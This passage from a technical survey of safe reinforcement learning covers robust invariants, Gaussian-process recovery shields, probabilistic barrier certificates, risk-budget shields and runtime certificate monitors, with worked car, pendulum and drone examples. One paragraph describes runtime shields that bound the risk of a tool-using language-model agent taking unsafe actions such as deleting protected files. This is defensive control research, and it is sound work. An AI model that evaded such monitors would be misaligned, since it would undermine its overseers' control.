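The bound on d can also cover errors unrelated to slipping. The car's transition rule changes the speed at once and then moves the car. A real car that brakes steadily from v to v − 1 travels v − ½ metres during the step, half a metre more than in the model. The old invariant x ≥ v(v − 1)/2 contains (10, 5), from which the modelled car stops just in front of the wall, but the real car needs 12.5 metres. The robust invariant requires 15 metres at that speed, which covers this error and leaves half a metre per step for actual slip.

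The same method works for the approximation s + f(s, π(s))·t that Zhu and colleagues use. If a variable's second derivative is at most M in magnitude, Taylor's theorem limits the error of one step to M·t²/2. For a pendulum with an angular acceleration of up to 200 degrees per second squared and a step of 0.01 seconds, the error in the angle is at most 0.01 degrees. The user adds this error to the disturbance bound and does the same for the angular velocity. M has to hold everywhere the system can go during the step, not just at its start.

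A system proved safe at every sampled state can still be unsafe between samples. A pendulum might swing past 30 degrees and return before the next measurement. If its speed stays below 30 degrees per second, it can swing out and back by at most 0.15 degrees in 0.01 seconds. Proving that every sampled angle stays below 29.85 degrees therefore also proves that the angle stays below 30 degrees between samples. The speed limit needs a similar margin, calculated from the largest acceleration. The car needs no margin because its distance to the wall never increases, so the distance is smallest at the end of each step. Reachability tools for differential equations can avoid the margin by enclosing the motion over the whole interval.

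Commands may also take effect late. If there is no slip but each action takes effect one step after the shield sends it, a car at (20, 4) with an acceleration already sent will move to (15, 5) whatever the shield does. Another acceleration would then take it to (9, 6), so the shield has to send the braking command at (20, 4) instead of waiting until (15, 5). To prove this safe, the user adds the pending action to the state and looks for an invariant of the enlarged system. If the delay varies, the proof has to cover every delay up to a known maximum. The RoboRacer shield allowed for its steering delay in a similar way.

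Sensor errors affect both the shield's check and the backup policy's action. If the distance sensor is accurate to within one metre, the true distance at a reading of 21 metres may be 20, so the shield has to use 20 in its check. On the slippery road at speed 4, it can then allow acceleration only when the reading is at least 22 metres. The backup policy also chooses its action from the reading. A policy that always brakes is unaffected by the error, but a pendulum policy that multiplies the measured angle by −12.05 multiplies the error by the same factor. The error then acts as another disturbance, and the invariant has to hold for every admissible error.

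### Dynamics learned from data

These margins all require someone to write down a transition rule. A Gaussian process can replace that rule with a statistical model that predicts the change in the state for any state and action, along with a variance for each prediction. The variance is small near recorded transitions and large where data are scarce. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli use such models to decide when a backup policy has to take over. Aegis also estimates its model from data, but its linear approximation gives no measure of its error.

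The recovery-based shield works much like model predictive shielding, but with predictions from the Gaussian processes. A state counts as recoverable if one step of the learned policy, followed by the backup policy, keeps the system safe for N steps and brings it into the backup policy's invariant set within that time. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a state can fail the test although some other action would save the system. Because of disturbances and sensor noise, the shield requires only that the state be recoverable with probability at least 1 − εt, where εt is the tolerance at step t. It checks this as follows:

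1. Start with an ellipsoid around the measured state, whose size depends on the sensor noise.
2. Use the Gaussian processes to predict an ellipsoid for each of the next N steps.
3. Allow the learned policy's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

The calculation needs no random sampling, which is a slow way to establish very small probabilities. If the system starts in the invariant set, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most the sum of the tolerances over all steps. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, that probability is at most 10 per cent over 1,000 steps. If the tolerances shrink fast enough from step to step, the bound extends to unlimited time, but the ellipsoids then grow and the shield becomes stricter.

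The assumptions are substantial. Someone must supply a linear backup policy and its invariant set beforehand, which takes considerable knowledge of a system whose dynamics are assumed to be unknown. The set must also be invariant under every disturbance and sensor error. This is hard to reconcile with Gaussian sensor noise, which is unbounded, because a large enough error makes a linear policy choose an extreme action. The Gaussian processes must be well calibrated, meaning the true next state stays within a stated multiple of the predicted uncertainty. The predicted distribution at each step must also be close to Gaussian, although nonlinear dynamics distort it.

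The published test also makes its ellipsoids too small, because it takes their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the radius is 3.72 standard deviations. With four variables, the state falls outside an ellipsoid of this size about 0.8 per cent of the time, almost eighty times the tolerance. If the safe set has flat sides, the radius is right for each side alone, but the risks add up across all the sides and predicted steps. A user can correct this by dividing the tolerance among those sides and steps.

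Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, it allowed no violations on any task. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated, which is when a real robot would need the shield most. Two methods that only penalise expected violations often earned more reward by being unsafe. In one obstacle task, the higher-scoring of these methods earned a reward of 34.2 and violated the constraint in every run, while the shielded policy earned 22.9. Model predictive shielding was also perfectly safe, but it used exact dynamics without noise.

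On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing. The robot still collected the full reward of 1,000 for not falling. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the backup policy and its small invariant set, so a better model of the dynamics would not have helped much. Finding larger invariant sets for such robots remains an open problem.

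### When certainty is out of reach

Suppose a drone hovers k metres from a wall in gusty wind. At each step it moves one metre away from the wall with probability 2/3 and one metre closer with probability 1/3. However far away it starts, k moves towards the wall in a row are possible, so no invariant can exclude a crash. But such a run is unlikely from a long way off, and a different kind of certificate can put a number on it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, state the conditions for a function B:

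1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
2. B(s) ≥ 1 for every s in Su.
3. From every safe state s, the expected value of B(s′) is at most B(s).

B may rise in a single step, but not on average, so the probability of ever reaching Su from s0 is at most B(s0). Suppose we freeze each run as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. B stays constant once a run is frozen, so the expected value of B at any time t is still at most B(s0). Let p be the probability that a run has become unsafe by time t. Those runs have B at least 1 and the others have B at least 0, so p is at most the expected value of B, which is at most B(s0). This bound doesn't depend on t, so it holds for unlimited time.

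For the drone, B = (1/2)^k works. It equals 1 at the wall, and its expected value after a step is

(1/3)·(1/2)^(k−1) + (2/3)·(1/2)^(k+1) = (1/2)^k.

From ten metres away, the drone therefore hits the wall with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, even if it hovers forever.

This works because the drone tends to drift away from the wall. Take instead the system x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise. The system keeps returning towards 0, and at every step there is some small chance of a jump beyond |x| = 2. Over unlimited time, such a jump is certain to happen. A useful claim has to set a time limit, and the third condition can then allow the expected value of B to rise by a small amount c per step. The same argument gives

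probability of reaching Su within T steps ≤ B(s0) + c·T.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. Suppose w has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system starts at 0 and runs for 100 steps. With B = x²/4, the expected value of B rises by at most 0.0025 per step, so the bound is 25 per cent. With B = x⁴/16, it rises by at most 0.0000225 per step, so the bound for the same system is about 0.2 per cent. A weak bound may therefore result from the choice of template rather than from an unsafe system, and so may a failed search for an invariant.

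Controlled invariant sets can also be probabilistic. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, require that from every state in the set some policy can keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still inside after N steps, the same guarantee covers the next N, but the risk accumulates. With N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 1,000 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

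Hashimoto and colleagues compute such sets from recorded transitions, assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features of the state and action. Their statistical guarantee covers a set chosen before looking at the data, and requires an independent dataset for each of the N stages of the calculation. In operation, a shield would instead reuse the same data to search for a set and then enlarge it. They describe this version as a practical procedure motivated by the theory, and say it needs a separate argument before it can be called certified.

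### Shields with a limit on total risk

A shield that limits the risk of each action separately doesn't limit the total risk. If it allows every action with a crash risk of 1 per cent, a policy that takes a hundred such actions has about a 63 per cent chance of crashing. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues show that the widely used δ-shields have this weakness. A δ-shield compares an action's risk with the lowest risk achievable from the current state, and doesn't account for the risks already taken.

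Keeping a running total of risk helps only partly. In the earlier coin-toss example, the risky action has an 8 per cent chance of a crash in either state A or state B, and the overall limit is 5 per cent. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk on the path it has observed and assumes the safest choices everywhere else. At A it counts half of the 8 per cent, or 4 per cent, so it allows the risky action. It does the same at B, so a policy that takes the risky action in both states has a total risk of 8 per cent, which is over the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices on the unseen path, so it blocks the risky action in both states. This is safe, but in the experiments the pessimistic shield was as restrictive as a classical one, which allows only the actions with the lowest achievable risk.

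Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from records of the actions a policy attempts. The program starts with the classical shield and goes through the recorded choices one by one, adding each to the shield's permitted choices if even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would respect the overall limit. In the coin-toss example, it permits the risky action in whichever state appears first in the records and refuses it in the other.

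The program can also build the shield during operation, provided it updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield immediately, the shield would allow the risky action at A in an episode that reached A, and at B in an episode that reached B. Each decision would look safe by itself, but together they would exceed the limit.

The effect is clear in a drone delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, where the drone's policy ignores safety:

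| Shield | Probability of an unsafe state | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from records beforehand | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The δ-shield had no effect here, and the drone exceeded the limit just as it did without a shield. The shield built beforehand used all of the permitted risk and allowed three times as many actions as the classical one. It had no advantage on the same task when the policy acted at random, probably because such a policy rarely repeats a recorded history. Shields that ignore history generalise faster, but they were often much more restrictive. All these guarantees assume that the user knows every transition probability exactly.

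When only a fixed dataset is available, the probabilities are uncertain as well. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with an interval around its estimate. With N observations of an action in a state, the interval extends by

√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

on each side, where δ is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. If δ is 0.0001, a hundred observations give a margin of 0.22 and ten thousand give 0.022. The shield then calculates each action's risk with the worst probabilities inside the intervals. Establishing a risk of 1 per cent in this way takes a great deal of data, unless the user knows that most transitions are impossible. Galesloot and colleagues do assume that the user knows which transitions can occur, as well as which states are unsafe.

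In the largest test by Galesloot and colleagues, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the ten worst of 1,000 shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole, for every dataset size. The benefit was greatest with little data. However, the shield limits the risk of each action separately and ignores past risk, so the total risk can still grow. In states where no action meets the limit, the shield allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

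*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to language models that use software tools. An unsafe state might be one in which the agent has deleted a protected file. The shield uses logs to bound the total risk over a task, whichever model it is applied to. The bound assumes that a short list of true-or-false facts captures everything relevant to the next outcome and that the user has listed every possible outcome. In a file-system test, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

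### Checking a certificate during operation

A model can be checked against observed behaviour, and the simplest check is of a disturbance bound. When the slippery car brakes from (20, 4), it should arrive at a distance of 16 to 17 metres. If an accurate sensor reads 15, the one-metre bound is wrong, and proofs that use it do not guarantee the car's safety. A thousand steps within the bound do not prove it right, because the car may still reach a more slippery patch of road.

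A more ambitious check verifies the certificate itself, but only near the current state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that a system visits only a tiny part of its state space. A grid that needs a trillion points to cover a six-variable system might need only a hundred along a single path. Their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach, then checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy.

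The monitor must detect a failure early enough for the system to stop. Suppose it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and an emergency stop takes one second. Each check must cover the next 1.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds cover the time the check takes and the wait until the next result. Under these conditions, a positive result means that the certificate holds throughout at least the next second, including between observations. A negative result means that a condition fails somewhere in the region, perhaps at a state the system would never visit. This result arrives early enough for the emergency stop.

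This guarantee holds only if the region contains the system's future path, so the monitor still needs a model that is reliable for about a second ahead. That is a much weaker requirement than a model that is reliable for all time. But the warning comes during operation, and it is useful only if the emergency response is safe. Even if every emergency stop succeeded, warnings every few minutes on a motorway would make the car unusable.

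For certificates whose expected value should not rise, a single increase proves nothing, because increases are normal. Cao, Wu and colleagues instead accumulate evidence in a number M that starts at 1. After each step they multiply it by

1 + λ·(B(s′) − B(s))

where they choose λ before they see s′. If B rises, M grows, and if B falls, M shrinks. They keep λ between 0 and 1/B(s), so M never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of M doesn't rise either, and the argument that bounded the probability of a crash now bounds the probability of a false alarm. M ever reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20, and the operator can check it at any time without weakening the bound.

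The bound applies to each episode separately, so 1,000 episodes with a valid certificate could produce about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, the user would have to divide α by 1,000 and raise the threshold to 20,000. The higher threshold delays real alarms.

There is no comparable bound on missed alarms. With the largest permitted λ at every step, M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm sounds only when B reaches 2, but unsafe states may have values as low as 1, so the system can crash before any alarm. Cao, Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by increasing λ when B has recently been rising and setting it to 0 when B has been falling. They report better detection from a wider range of starts, though the alarm did not always sound earlier. They also tested the monitor on a robot policy that acts on images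 and language. Combined with a fixed emergency response, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs but did not prevent all of them, and it added 0.43 milliseconds per step. Even with a valid certificate, a crash remains possible because the certificate only limits its probability.
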